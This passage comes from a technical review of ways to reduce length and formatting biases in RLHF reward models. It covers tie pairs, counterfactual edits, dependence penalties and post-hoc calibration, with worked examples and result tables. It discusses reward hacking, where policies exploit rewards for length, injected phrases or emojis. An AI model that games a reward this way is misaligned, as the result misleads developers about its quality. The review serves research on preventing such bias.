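Part of RRM's gain may therefore come from offsetting length bias, which reweighting could do more easily. One could test this by replacing the filtered pairs with a random sample of equal size, or with off-topic responses matched for length. Liu and colleagues suggest matching artifacts between paired responses as future work.

### Does RRM remove the artifact's effect?

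Liu and colleagues also claim that training on the original and new pairs together removes any effect of the artifact on the label. Without such an effect, the artifact should be independent of the label once the two responses are fixed, and also once the contextual signal is fixed. They argue that an effect would violate both conditions and so contradict the way they built the new pairs.

The argument doesn't show that the trained model is unbiased. Fixing the responses also fixes their length, so the first condition holds whether or not annotators care about length. The original pairs also stay in the training set with their biased labels, and the filter upsets any balance the new pairs had.

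More seriously, a reward model can fit all the new pairs and stay biased. Suppose its score includes the term v × relevance × length, where relevance is 1 for a response that belongs to the prompt and 0 otherwise. When neither response belongs to the prompt, the term is zero for both and the tie holds. When only one does, a large enough weight on relevance gives that response the higher score. In the original pairs, both responses are relevant, so length affects the score as much as before. A policy also nearly always writes relevant responses, so the bias would remain in the cases where it does harm.

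Liu and colleagues tested whether a network learns such a term by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses before training. They then added the same prefix to between 5% and 50% of a policy's candidate responses and used each model to select the best of 8 or 64. RRM selected responses with the prefix less often than the ordinary ranker did. A second test with emojis gave a similar result. The method can thus weaken an artifact that nobody named in advance, but the proof does not guarantee that it removes one.

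Some prompt-independent preferences are also legitimate. If one response is safe and the other harmful, moving both to an unrelated prompt gets the pair labeled a tie. A harmful response that annotators rejected can also be labeled the winner over a harmless off-topic one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest screening the new pairs with a separate safety model. Their ranker improved on safety, but when Srivastava and colleagues trained an RRM ranker on other data, its safety accuracy fell from 77.48% to 74.70%.

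### Crome: edit the quality, then swap the question

Srivastava and colleagues designed Crome to teach the reward model finer distinctions than relevance. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as factual accuracy or clarity. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model should score an improved answer above the original and a degraded answer below it.

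Crome then places pairs of answers, both original and edited, under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. It filters the new pairs much as RRM does, keeping those on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. The final loss combines the Bradley-Terry loss with the tie loss at equal weight. (The printed formula subtracts the tie loss, which would reward large gaps between tied responses. The surrounding text makes clear that the aim is to bring those gaps to zero, so anyone implementing the method should add it.)

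Using an edited pair twice, once under its own question and once as a tie under an unrelated question, helps when an upgrade also makes the answer longer. Suppose an upgrade adds 1 unit of quality and 200 words, and the reward model gives a weight of 0.5 to each unit of quality and each 100 words. At a learning rate of 1, training on the pair under its own question raises the quality weight by 0.18 and the length weight by 0.36. Under the unrelated question, the added quality no longer matters, so the reward gap of 1.0 comes from length alone, and training on the tie lowers the length weight by 0.46. The net effect is a higher quality weight and a slightly lower length weight. As with RRM, the reward model could still learn to reward length only in relevant answers.

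The table compares scalar reward models built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on UltraFeedback, a large preference data set. reWordBench changes the wording or format of benchmark examples without changing their meaning.

| Accuracy | Ordinary model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.85% | 69.15% | 65.83% |
| RewardBench, safety | 69.30% | 73.13% | 84.05% |
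| RewardBench, reasoning | 91.17% | 94.35% | 95.70% |
| reWordBench, average | 61.48% | 65.69% | 69.81% |
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.60% | 74.75% | 74.00% |

Crome's advantage over RRM comes mostly from safety, while RRM does better on hard chat. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source barely changed, so a developer checking only that figure would have missed the improvement elsewhere.

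In best-of-n selection on the RewardBench prompts, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 14% at n = 4. At n = 32, it preferred Crome's in 45% and the ordinary model's in 22%. Crome won about two thirds of the decided comparisons in both cases, so its advantage stayed about the same under stronger selection.

Srivastava and colleagues also compared several kinds of tie. Quality edits alone did worst of all the variants, which fits the fact that a well-made quality edit has no length gap. Ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content while keeping the rejected answer's style.

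Some of the benefit may come from what Gemini has learned about good answers. With the weaker Gemma 3 27B as the editor, the ranker version of Crome scored 85.15% on RewardBench, down from 87.84% with Gemini but still above RRM's 82.53%.

Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, for yes-or-no attributes and ideal edits, the error in Crome's learned quality weights grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features. The theorem assumes that changing a quality attribute doesn't change any spurious one. In their discussion of ties, however, they accept that such changes happen, as when a clearer answer is also longer, so the theorem doesn't cover the most likely way for an edit to go wrong.

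### Edit length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) target length alone in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*. They took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer and asked GPT-4o-mini for two kinds of edit. Content-fixed edits change a response's length but keep its meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. Length-fixed edits make the content worse, for example by removing details or substituting false ones, but keep the response within its original length range (one of five). A classifier checked whether each edit had preserved or changed the meaning as intended, and rejected about 1% or less.

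Kim and colleagues get their labels from a reward model. Suppose it prefers a long response A to a short response B. If its preference reverses when A is shortened to B's length, they call the comparison a flip. When more than half of a pair's comparisons flip, as happened for 47% of pairs, they treat the original preference as length bias. They then train on the flipped comparisons, with B chosen over the shortened A. For the same pairs, they also train the model to prefer each original response to a degraded version of the same length.

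A flip shows that length influenced the reward model, but not that B is better. If the model can barely judge content, its preference at equal length is close to random, and selecting the cases where it favoured B turns that noise into labels. The edit may also have made A worse.

Another problem follows from the gap table. The shortened A matches B's length, and the degraded responses match their originals in length, so nearly all the training pairs have a length gap close to zero. In a linear model, training on these pairs would leave an existing length weight unchanged. Pairing A with its own shortened version and labelling the pair a tie would help, but Kim and colleagues exclude ties.

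They fine-tuned an existing reward model in two ways, adjusting either all of its weights or only a small set of added ones (LoRA). The last row of the table covers human-labelled pairs in which the preferred response was clearly shorter.

| Accuracy | Before | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 49.7% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, chat | 71.8% | 73.2% | 49.1% |
| Pairs in which the shorter response won | 24.9% | 24.8% | 49.3% |

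With LoRA, the length bias stayed the same, as the linear model predicts. Full fine-tuning doubled accuracy on the last row, but only to 49.3%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on chat fell to chance. The fully fine-tuned model seems to have lost much of its ability to tell good responses from bad ones along with its preference for length. The RewardBench average could hardly have shown any harm, because it was already near chance before fine-tuning, yet Kim and colleagues interpret the results as removing the bias without harming general performance.

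The policy results are much better and hard to reconcile with this. After PPO against the fully fine-tuned model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 37%, compared with 19% for PPO against the original model, and the average length fell from 2,048 to 1,118. Shorter outputs alone don't explain the gain, since an ODIN policy with an average length of 1,026 had a win rate of only 12%. The reward model may have learned something about the policy's outputs that the benchmarks don't measure. Until someone explains the gain, the experiment only weakly supports using a reward model's own flips as labels.

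### Keep the response and change the length requirement

A reward model that ignores length can't detect whether a response obeys a user's 100-word limit. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to train reward models to account for such instructions and to stop favouring longer responses elsewhere.

One method compares the same response under two prompts, with and without a length requirement. For a chosen response of 300 words, it adds a requirement to the prompt that the response breaks, such as "150 words or less", and trains the reward model to score the response higher under the original prompt. For a rejected response, it adds a requirement that the response meets and trains the model to score the response higher with the requirement. The model trains on these pairs together with the ordinary ones.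 Building the new pairs requires only a word count, and no model edits the responses, so their text can't acquire unwanted changes.

Since the response is the same on both sides, every feature of the response alone has a gap of zero. The prompt-only term no longer cancels, though, and the training has to control it. Suppose a length requirement adds k to the score just by being there, and the response gains m for meeting it or loses m for breaking it. The reward gaps are then

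chosen response: m − k

rejected response: m + k

With both kinds of pair, increasing m lowers the loss on each, while the gradients with respect to k cancel when k is zero. With only the chosen responses, the model can lower the loss by making k negative, which penalises every prompt that contains a length requirement.

When Cai and colleagues trained a reward model without the rejected-response pairs, it scored responses lower if the prompt included a length requirement, even when the responses met it. To measure how well a model judges quality, they had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, so that the better response was shorter in one version and longer in the other. A model that judges by length alone would be right 50% of the time.

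| Accuracy on length-balanced pairs | Qwen2 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 60.75% | 55.59% |
| ODIN | 63.56% | 60.90% |
| Both kinds of prompt pair | 71.47% | 72.44% |
| Chosen-response pairs only | 57.71% | 52.13% |
| Rejected-response pairs only | 59.31% | 58.51% |

Policies trained with PPO also improved. With the Qwen2 reward model, average response length fell from 671 to 308, and the win rate against the starting model rose from 38% to 44%.

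Learning to follow length requirements also makes the model fairer when the prompt has none, but it is less clear why. Cai and colleagues suggest that explicit practice turns an unnoticed length bias into an understanding of length that the model can apply when asked. But a preference for long responses that is equally strong under both prompts cancels out in their new pairs, so the loss does not directly reduce it. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, though the gains are large and consistent across the models they tested, which have up to 8 billion parameters.

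### When an edit changes more than intended

Methods that rewrite responses depend on the editing model changing only what the developer asked for. A model told to remove a fact may also fix the grammar, soften the tone or add phrases it tends to overuse. Each extra change creates another difference in features between the two responses, which affects the Bradley-Terry loss just as the intended difference does.

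Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *RATE* while measuring what reward models respond to. They asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, and it nearly always corrected typos too. They also rewrote responses twice, first reversing the sentiment and then restoring it. The distribution of reward scores ended up different from the original, which would not have happened if the rewrites had changed only the sentiment.

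Their correction is to compare the first rewrite with the second and ignore the original. For a response that starts out negative, the effect of positive sentiment is

r(rewritten as positive) − r(rewritten as positive, then back to negative)

Suppose positive sentiment adds 0.3 to a score and correcting typos adds 0.5. A negative response with typos scores 1.0. Rewriting it to be positive also corrects the typos, so the rewrite scores 1.8. Rewriting that back to negative gives 1.5. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.8, which includes the effect of correcting typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct 0.3, because neither has typos.

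Reber and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effects must add to the reward without interacting with the target attribute or the other fixed features. Correcting typos plausibly meets the first assumption. Changing length probably doesn't, because shortening an answer can delete facts that a later expansion can't recover, while lengthening one can introduce new claims.

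RATE only measures bias, but the same idea can improve the pairs used to train a reward model. A developer who wants a plain and a formatted answer to tie could pair two rewrites instead of an original and a rewrite, so that the editor's habits appear in both answers and cancel.

It also matters, for the same reason, whether the edited text is the chosen or the rejected response. If every edit is a degradation, the editor's style always appears in the rejected response, and the reward model can lower its loss by recognising that style. Half of the training data from Kim and colleagues consists of such pairs, which might help explain why their model did so poorly on text without these edits. Crome uses upgrades as well as degradations, so the editor's style appears in both chosen and rejected responses, though it balances exactly only if the two kinds of edit are equally common and leave equally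 strong traces.

Checking the labels is worthwhile but does not solve this problem. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes using an auditing model to compare each original with its edit in both orders, and keeping the edit only if the two verdicts agree. This catches edits that failed to change the quality, but an edit that inserts an error and also doubles the length can pass. A developer should therefore recompute the gap statistics on the edited pairs and train a small classifier to tell edited responses from originals. If the classifier succeeds easily, the reward model can probably learn the same distinction.

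Simple edits avoid much of the risk. Moya and colleagues ran an emoji experiment in which a script inserted up to eight small blue diamonds into a response without changing its words. Few features are as easy to isolate, though, and no script can lengthen an explanation naturally.

Another option is to use edits only to find suspicious pairs. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use rules to strip formatting, filler and template phrases from the chosen response. They measure how far this moves the reward gap and how often it reverses the preference, and combine the two into a sensitivity score. The original pair then gets the weight

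max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

in the Bradley-Terry loss. The edited text never enters the training data, so the reward model can't learn to recognise it.

DynaCF raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0% on Hard pairs and from 74.4% to 78.2% on Normal pairs, while accuracy on Easy pairs stayed at about 91%. These gains depended on updating the weights during training. When the weights were computed only once, before training, Hard accuracy fell to 38.5%, below ordinary training, probably because an untrained reward model's sensitivities are a poor guide to the biases it will later acquire. DynaCF also depends on the edits preserving quality. If stripping the formatting turns clear numbered instructions into a confusing paragraph, the reward model is right to lower its score, and DynaCF will reduce the weight of a good training pair.

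## Penalise dependence on the bias feature

Instead of editing responses, a developer can keep the ordinary pairs and add a penalty to the loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × dependence of the reward on the bias feature

The penalty requires only the value of the feature for each response. The constant λ sets how much fit to the labels the developer gives up to reduce dependence. ODIN has such a term, based on the linear correlation between score and length. Later methods can detect more complicated forms of dependence, but with pairs, the choice between penalising the scores of single responses and penalising the gaps between them also matters.

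### Correlation with a fitted length curve

Linear correlation can miss a strong dependence. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 words are equally common and always score 0, 1 and 0, length fully determines the score, yet the correlation is zero. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore penalise the correlation between the score and a learned nonlinear function of length.

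Their method, FiMi-RM, starts from a reward model trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which has picked up the length bias. A small network then receives only the length of each response and learns to output a number r̂ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score r. After that, the two models take turns, switching every eight steps. The small network refits its curve, and the reward model trains on

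Bradley-Terry loss + |ρ(r, r̂)|

where ρ is again the Pearson correlation over a batch. In the example with three answers, the small network can output 0, 1 and 0, so the penalty is 1. If no function of length correlates with the score, the average score must be the same at every length.

The fitted curve for the uncorrected reward model flattened beyond about 100 tokens and sometimes fell slightly, so a fixed penalty per token would overcorrect long responses.

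Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 pairs from rm-static, where the chosen response was longer in 58% of the test pairs.

| Accuracy | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen2.5 7B* | | | |
| Ordinary reward model | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| *Gemma 2 9B* | | | |
| Ordinary reward model | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
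| ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The difference between the last two columns shrank from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma, with little change in overall accuracy. In best-of-8 selection with the Gemma model, the average answer length fell from 179 tokens to 123, and the length-controlled win rate against the starting model rose from 62.9% to 66.7%. Policies trained with DPO on pairs relabelled by FiMi-RM gave answers about 30% shorter than policies trained on pairs relabelled by the ordinary model, and their win rates were again higher.

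### Differences between whole distributions

The score can depend on length even when short and long answers have the same average score. For example, short answers could all score about 1 while half of the long ones score −1 and half score 3. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the whole distributions of scores.

They start from a stronger requirement, counterfactual invariance, which means that a response's score would stay the same if only its length changed. Testing this directly requires counterfactual pairs, which they consider too hard to obtain, so they enforce one of its consequences, that scores are statistically independent of length. A reward model can satisfy this weaker condition without being invariant.

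In their method, responses go into bins by length, and the penalty adds up the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between every two bins. For scores a, a′ from one bin and b, b′ from another,

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here k measures how similar two scores are. A common choice is exp(−(a − b)²/2), which is 1 for equal scores and close to 0 for scores that are far apart. If two bins have the same distribution of scores, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero. The paper's text describes a penalty on the network's internal representation of the response, but the printed loss applies the penalty to the reward.

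The "unconditional" version of the penalty puts chosen and rejected responses into the same bins, while the "conditional" version computes the penalty separately for each group.

In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared in the chosen response in 80% of the training pairs and in the rejected response in the other 20%. After PPO against an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers to 92.7% of test prompts contained the phrase. The unconditional penalty lowered that share to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. To test length bias, Wang and colleagues had reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt, and stronger penalties moved shorter responses up the ranking. Across many training runs, policies trained with the penalty won more often than those trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

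Another experiment turns a classification task into pairs, but its results are harder to interpret. The prompt contains a review, and the responses are the words "positive" and "negative". In the training data, every positive review mentions a certain concept, such as food. Both responses share the prompt, so the gap in this bias feature is always zero. A reward model could score "positive" +1 and "negative" −1 whenever the review mentions food, and reverse the scores otherwise. The scores would have the same distribution with and without food, so the unconditional penalty would be zero even though the concept determines every answer.

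Even so, the measured bias fell in most cases. On film reviews, the unconditional version also raised average accuracy from about 74% to 88%, while the conditional version lowered it to about 59%. An unconditional penalty on scores cannot detect the simplest form of this bias, so part of the improvement probably has another cause, such as more stable reinforcement learning.

### Single scores or gaps

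FiMi-RM, ODIN and both versions of the causal reward model measure dependence on the bias feature using the scores of single responses, pooled across prompts. Each score includes a constant for its prompt that pairwise training does not determine.

Two example prompts illustrate the problem. Prompt A has answers of 100 and 200 words, and prompt B has answers of 500 and 600 words. In the MMD column, A's answers fall in one length bin and B's in another.

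| Scores | A, 100 words | A, 200 words | B, 500 words | B, 600 words | Pooled correlation | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | +0.88 | 1.56 |
| After subtracting 2 from B's scores | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.24 | 0 |

In both rows, the longer answer in each pair scores 0.5 less than the shorter one, so the reward gaps and the Bradley-Terry loss are identical. The original scores look strongly biased towards length only because prompt B has longer answers and a higher constant. After the subtraction, the correlation changes sign and the MMD disappears, but the model prefers the shorter answer to each prompt as strongly as before.

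A correlation penalty would make the original scores worse. If training could move the four scores directly, the gradient of the penalty would raise the score of the shorter answer in each pair and lower the score of the longer one, which would strengthen the reward model's existing preference for the shorter answer.

The penalty can also fail to remove a real length bias. Suppose the preferences are reversed, so that the longer answer in each pair scores 0.5 more. If A's scores are 0.5 and 1.0 and B's are 0.375 and 0.875, the pooled correlation between length and score is zero, because the covariance within prompts and the covariance between prompts cancel. Training can produce this result by adjusting the constant added to each prompt's scores, which doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

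Measuring the dependence with a fitted curve or a set of bins doesn't rule this out. When many prompts have answers of overlapping lengths, the prompt constants can largely flatten the average score across lengths while the length preference within pairs remains.

The published results suggest that these penalties do more than shift the constant added to every score for a prompt. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the rankings of 50 responses are also within one prompt, so these constants cannot affect either measure. The constants that would cancel the penalty may also be hard for a network to learn, particularly if length varies mostly between answers to the same prompt. But the penalties may only shift constants on another data set, and a plot of score against length over many prompts won't reveal that failure.

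Correlating reward gaps with length gaps avoids the problem, provided each pair enters the calculation in both orders. In the example, both length gaps (longer minus shorter) are 100 and both reward gaps are −0.5, so the correlation is undefined because neither gap varies. Adding the reversed pairs, with gaps of −100 and +0.5, gives a correlation of −1, which correctly describes a model that always prefers the shorter answer.

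### Mutual information between gaps and length

The method of Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, works on pairs from the start. Called DIR, it penalises mutual information, which is the average of

log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

over the joint distribution of two quantities a and b. The average is zero only if the two are independent, so it captures nonlinear dependence too.

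For length, b records whether the chosen response is the longer one. The other quantity is Δh, the network's final internal state for the chosen response minus its state for the rejected one. A small classifier q learns to predict b from Δh, and the penalty is an estimate based on how well it does:

average over pairs i of [log q(bᵢ | Δhᵢ) − average over pairs j of log q(bⱼ | Δhᵢ)]

The first term measures how well the classifier predicts the pair's own label, and the second how well the same prediction fits labels from the whole batch. Take a batch in which the chosen response is longer half the time. If the classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the first term is −0.11, the second is −1.20 and the penalty is 1.10. If Δh reveals nothing about length and the classifier can only answer 0.5, the penalty is zero. In each training step, the classifier first improves its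 predictions, and the reward model then changes Δh to make prediction harder. (The printed loss has an extra minus sign, which would reward dependence. Anyone implementing the method should follow the stated aim and minimise the expression above.)

Anything the prompt adds equally to both internal states cancels in Δh, so it cannot change the penalty. The reward gap is a weighted sum of the entries of Δh, so it cannot contain more information about length than Δh does. But Δh can contain information about length that the score never uses, and the penalty removes that too.

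Li and colleagues also tried giving the classifier both internal states side by side instead of their difference. Using the difference gave higher accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat pairs (83.6% against 78.9%) but about a point lower accuracy on safety, and most other results were close.

The tests of DIR on length bias mix the two kinds of measurement. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.53 with the ordinary loss to 0.47 with DIR, but this correlation pools single scores across prompts. Another experiment used training data from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled data set, with "Yes, you are right." added to some responses in 40% of it. One model had a penalty for length alone, and another had penalties for both length and the phrase.

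| RM-Bench | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy − Hard | Pooled length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 89.0 | 72.8 | 39.9 | 49.2 | 0.48 |
| Length penalty | 88.7 | 72.4 | 44.3 | 44.4 | 0.42 |
| Length and phrase penalties | 88.0 | 75.1 | 46.9 | 41.1 | 0.44 |

The model with only the length penalty is the less biased of the two debiased models when measured by the pooled correlation, but the more biased when measured by the difference between Easy and Hard, which compares responses to the same prompt. The differences are small, RM-Bench also varies formatting, and the two measures agreed when 80% of the data contained the phrase. Still, a developer who used the pooled correlation to choose between these models could pick the wrong one.

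Li and colleagues got cleaner evidence from a test of formatting. They added a small number of pairs to the training data in which a response with bold text or a list beat an otherwise identical plain one. An ordinary reward model then scored the formatted response higher in 89.0% of such comparisons for bold text and 92.5% for lists. With DIR, the rates were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the 50% expected if formatting had no effect on the scores.

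DIR also improved policies. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained using PPO with the DIR reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 19.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 13.2% for a policy trained with an openly available Skywork reward model. DIR increased the reward model's training time from 50 to 67 minutes.

### Subtract the average score for each prompt

A developer who wants to penalise single scores can estimate the prompt constant and subtract it first. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with a method called Prompt Bias Calibration (PBC). A second linear layer reads the network's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the response begins, and outputs an estimate C(x). Training adds a small multiple of

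(r(chosen) − C(x))² + (r(rejected) − C(x))²

to the Bradley-Terry loss. For given scores, the best C(x) is their average, so C(x) learns the typical score for the prompt. The calibrated reward is r(x, y) − C(x).

As a side effect, the extra term discourages the model from separating good responses from bad ones, because it equals half the squared reward gap even when C(x) is exactly the average.

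PBC was designed for a different problem. If every response to "write an academic paper" is formatted as a paper, the loss can't separate the prompt's effect on the score from the format's. The reward model may then learn to reward the format itself, and a policy asked for a short brief can gain reward by writing a paper. Subtracting C(x) can't correct this directly, because it doesn't change the ranking of responses to the same prompt. In one published example, the prompt requested an advertising phrase. The ordinary model ranked a technology article above an advertisement, and the PBC model reversed them. That change must have come from training with the extra term.

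PBC alone does not target length either. A combined version, LPBC, adds length and quality heads like ODIN's, but subtracts each head's estimated prompt constant before computing its correlation with length. In the example with two prompts, the average scores are 0.75 and 2.75, and subtracting them leaves +0.25 and −0.25 for each prompt. The correlation is then −0.24, whatever the prompt constants are.

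This solves most of the problem. Once every prompt's scores average zero, the between-prompt part of the covariance is also zero, so the sign of the correlation reflects the preference within prompts. The size of the correlation is still misleading, because LPBC uses plain response length, which also varies between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average length as well would give a correlation of −1. The correction also depends on C(x) being accurate, and errors in C(x) that vary with typical answer length would bring the original problem back.

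Wang and colleagues compared LPBC with ODIN plus PBC, which has the same heads but computes the length correlation from unadjusted scores. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, policies trained from Llama 2 7B scored 3.67 with LPBC and 3.21 with ODIN plus PBC. Each method scored higher on two of four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. These results slightly favour LPBC, but the benchmarks measure general ability, so they don't show whether correcting for the prompt constant reduced length bias.

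### When independence is the wrong target

Computing the penalty on gaps makes it measure the right quantity, but complete independence from length may still be too strong a requirement. Zhao and colleagues raise this doubt about their own method.

Consider a reward model whose reward gap equals the true quality gap, and give both the quality gap and the length gap a standard deviation of 1. If longer answers tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two gaps, the reward gap also has a correlation of 0.5 with length, although the model pays no attention to length. To bring this to zero, the model has to change its reward gap to

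quality gap − 0.5 × length gap

Like a model corrected with a length-only regression, the penalised model now prefers the shorter of two equally good answers. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, it also ranks only 83% of pairs correctly by quality, down from 100%. A strong penalty removes more of the quality signal when quality and length are more closely correlated, so with a correlation of 0.9 the figure would be 64%.

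Li and colleagues' results at two penalty strengths show this kind of trade-off. Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased Hard accuracy on RM-Bench from 47.9% to 64.4%, but lowered Normal accuracy from 73.6% to 71.3% and Easy accuracy from 88.9% to 74.9%. Style therefore mattered less, but the model may also have lost some ability to recognise quality.

Using the preference label partly solves this problem. The conditional MMD penalty compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses. DIR does something similar by always subtracting the rejected response's state from the chosen one's. Suppose a reward model scores every chosen response exactly 1 higher than the rejected one, in data where the longer response is chosen 60% of the time. The model's preferences correlate with length, but the lead is the same whether the chosen response is longer or shorter, so DIR would not penalise the score.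 If DIR subtracted the states in random order, the penalty would push the model away from correct labels.

However, conditioning on the label is a problem if annotators themselves favour length. Suppose they give longer answers a bonus worth 1 unit of quality, and the quality gap (longer minus shorter) is equally often −2, −0.5, +0.5 and +2. Annotators choose the longer answer in the last three cases, where it is better by 0.67 on average. They choose the shorter answer only when it is better by 2. A perfect reward model, which scores quality alone, has an average reward gap of 0.67 when the chosen response is longer and 2 when it is shorter. The penalty would treat that difference as dependence on length. Adding 0.67 to the score of every longer answer would make the two averages equal, so the penalty would push a perfect model towards the annotators' bias.

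This is a general problem in causal inference. Quality and length both affect the label, so holding the label fixed creates a correlation between them. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) excludes such downstream variables when it adjusts DPO for outside influences on preferences. It adjusts for the task given to annotators, or for the online community an answer came from, and assumes that every factor influencing both the texts and the labels has been observed.

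The developer usually wants the reward gap to be independent of the length gap among pairs with the same quality gap. Enforcing this requires a quality measure for both responses that does not itself depend on length. It also requires pairs with a good range of length gaps at each level of quality gap. The penalty then compares only pairs at the same level. Training on ties is the special case in which the quality gap is zero.

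Program tests or checked facts could supply such a measure. A second rating from the same annotators usually could not, because it would reflect the same preference for length. If the measure captures only part of quality, such as correctness but not clarity, the longer of two answers that it rates equally may still be clearer. In that case, the penalty will also reduce the reward for clarity.

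## Compare with corrections made after training, and test for side effects

All the methods so far require training or retraining the reward model. A developer who already has a trained reward model can instead remove the bias from its scores or internal activations without changing its weights. This usually takes little compute, so it is the baseline that a training-time method should beat.

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per character, often 0.001, so 1,000 extra characters lower a response's score by one point. But reward models score on different scales, so the same penalty can be too strong for one and have almost no effect on another.

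### Subtract a fitted length curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the length effect from the model's own scores. They assume that each score is the sum of an unbiased reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias at a given length, they take a large batch of scored responses and fit a line to those of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. The corrected reward gap is

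reward gap − (fitted score at the first response's length − fitted score at the second's)

For example, responses of about 400 words might score 1.8 on average and responses of about 200 words 1.0. If a 400-word response scores 2.0 and a 200-word one scores 1.5, subtracting these averages changes the reward gap from 0.5 to −0.3, so the shorter response scores higher.

Calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one CPU. On RewardBench, the average absolute correlation between length and score across 33 reward models fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Calibration on top of the fixed penalty raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average, and the largest loss was about one point. Huang and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on pairs labelled by calibrated rewards. Length-controlled win rates were about 9.5 points higher for Llama 3 8B and 7 points higher for Gemma 2 9B than with uncalibrated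 labels.

The method assumes that the true reward gap between two answers averages zero at every combination of their lengths. If longer answers in the batch really are better, the method overcorrects, as a length-only regression does in a product of experts.

The fit also pools responses to different prompts, so each prompt's arbitrary constant affects the curve. In the earlier example with two prompts, a straight line through the four original scores rises by 0.44 per 100 words, although the longer answer to each prompt scores 0.5 less than the shorter one. Subtracting the line widens that gap to 0.94, which nearly doubles the preference for shorter answers.

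There is evidence that pooling causes problems in real reward models too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested calibration on 64 responses to each of 512 prompts. Across five reward models, calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But within prompts it rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and three models went from favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones.

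### Remove a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues propose a different correction, which they call mechanistic reward shaping. It changes h, the network's final internal state for a response. They average h over examples with a feature, subtract the average over matched examples without it, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p, which they remove from every response:

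corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, the correction removes the entire component of h along p. If the score is a weighted sum w · h, the correction subtracts α(p · h)(p · w) from it. For example, if two responses differ by 3 along p and p · w = 0.5, setting α = 1 reduces their reward gap by 1.5. This has the same effect as deleting the part of w that points along p, so the correction can stop the score from using a feature but can't add information to h.

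Three of the five reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one came from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one was an older model built on DeBERTa. To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school math problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. The padded answers averaged 477 words, and the unpadded correct answers averaged 171. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the correct answer scored higher than the wrong one.

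| Reward model | Concise, before | Padded, before | Concise, after | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model favours padding, but the four newer models penalise it so much that they often prefer a wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and may have overcorrected. Removing the length direction narrows the difference for every model. The corrected DeBERTa model does no better than guessing, so the 83.7% came from length alone.

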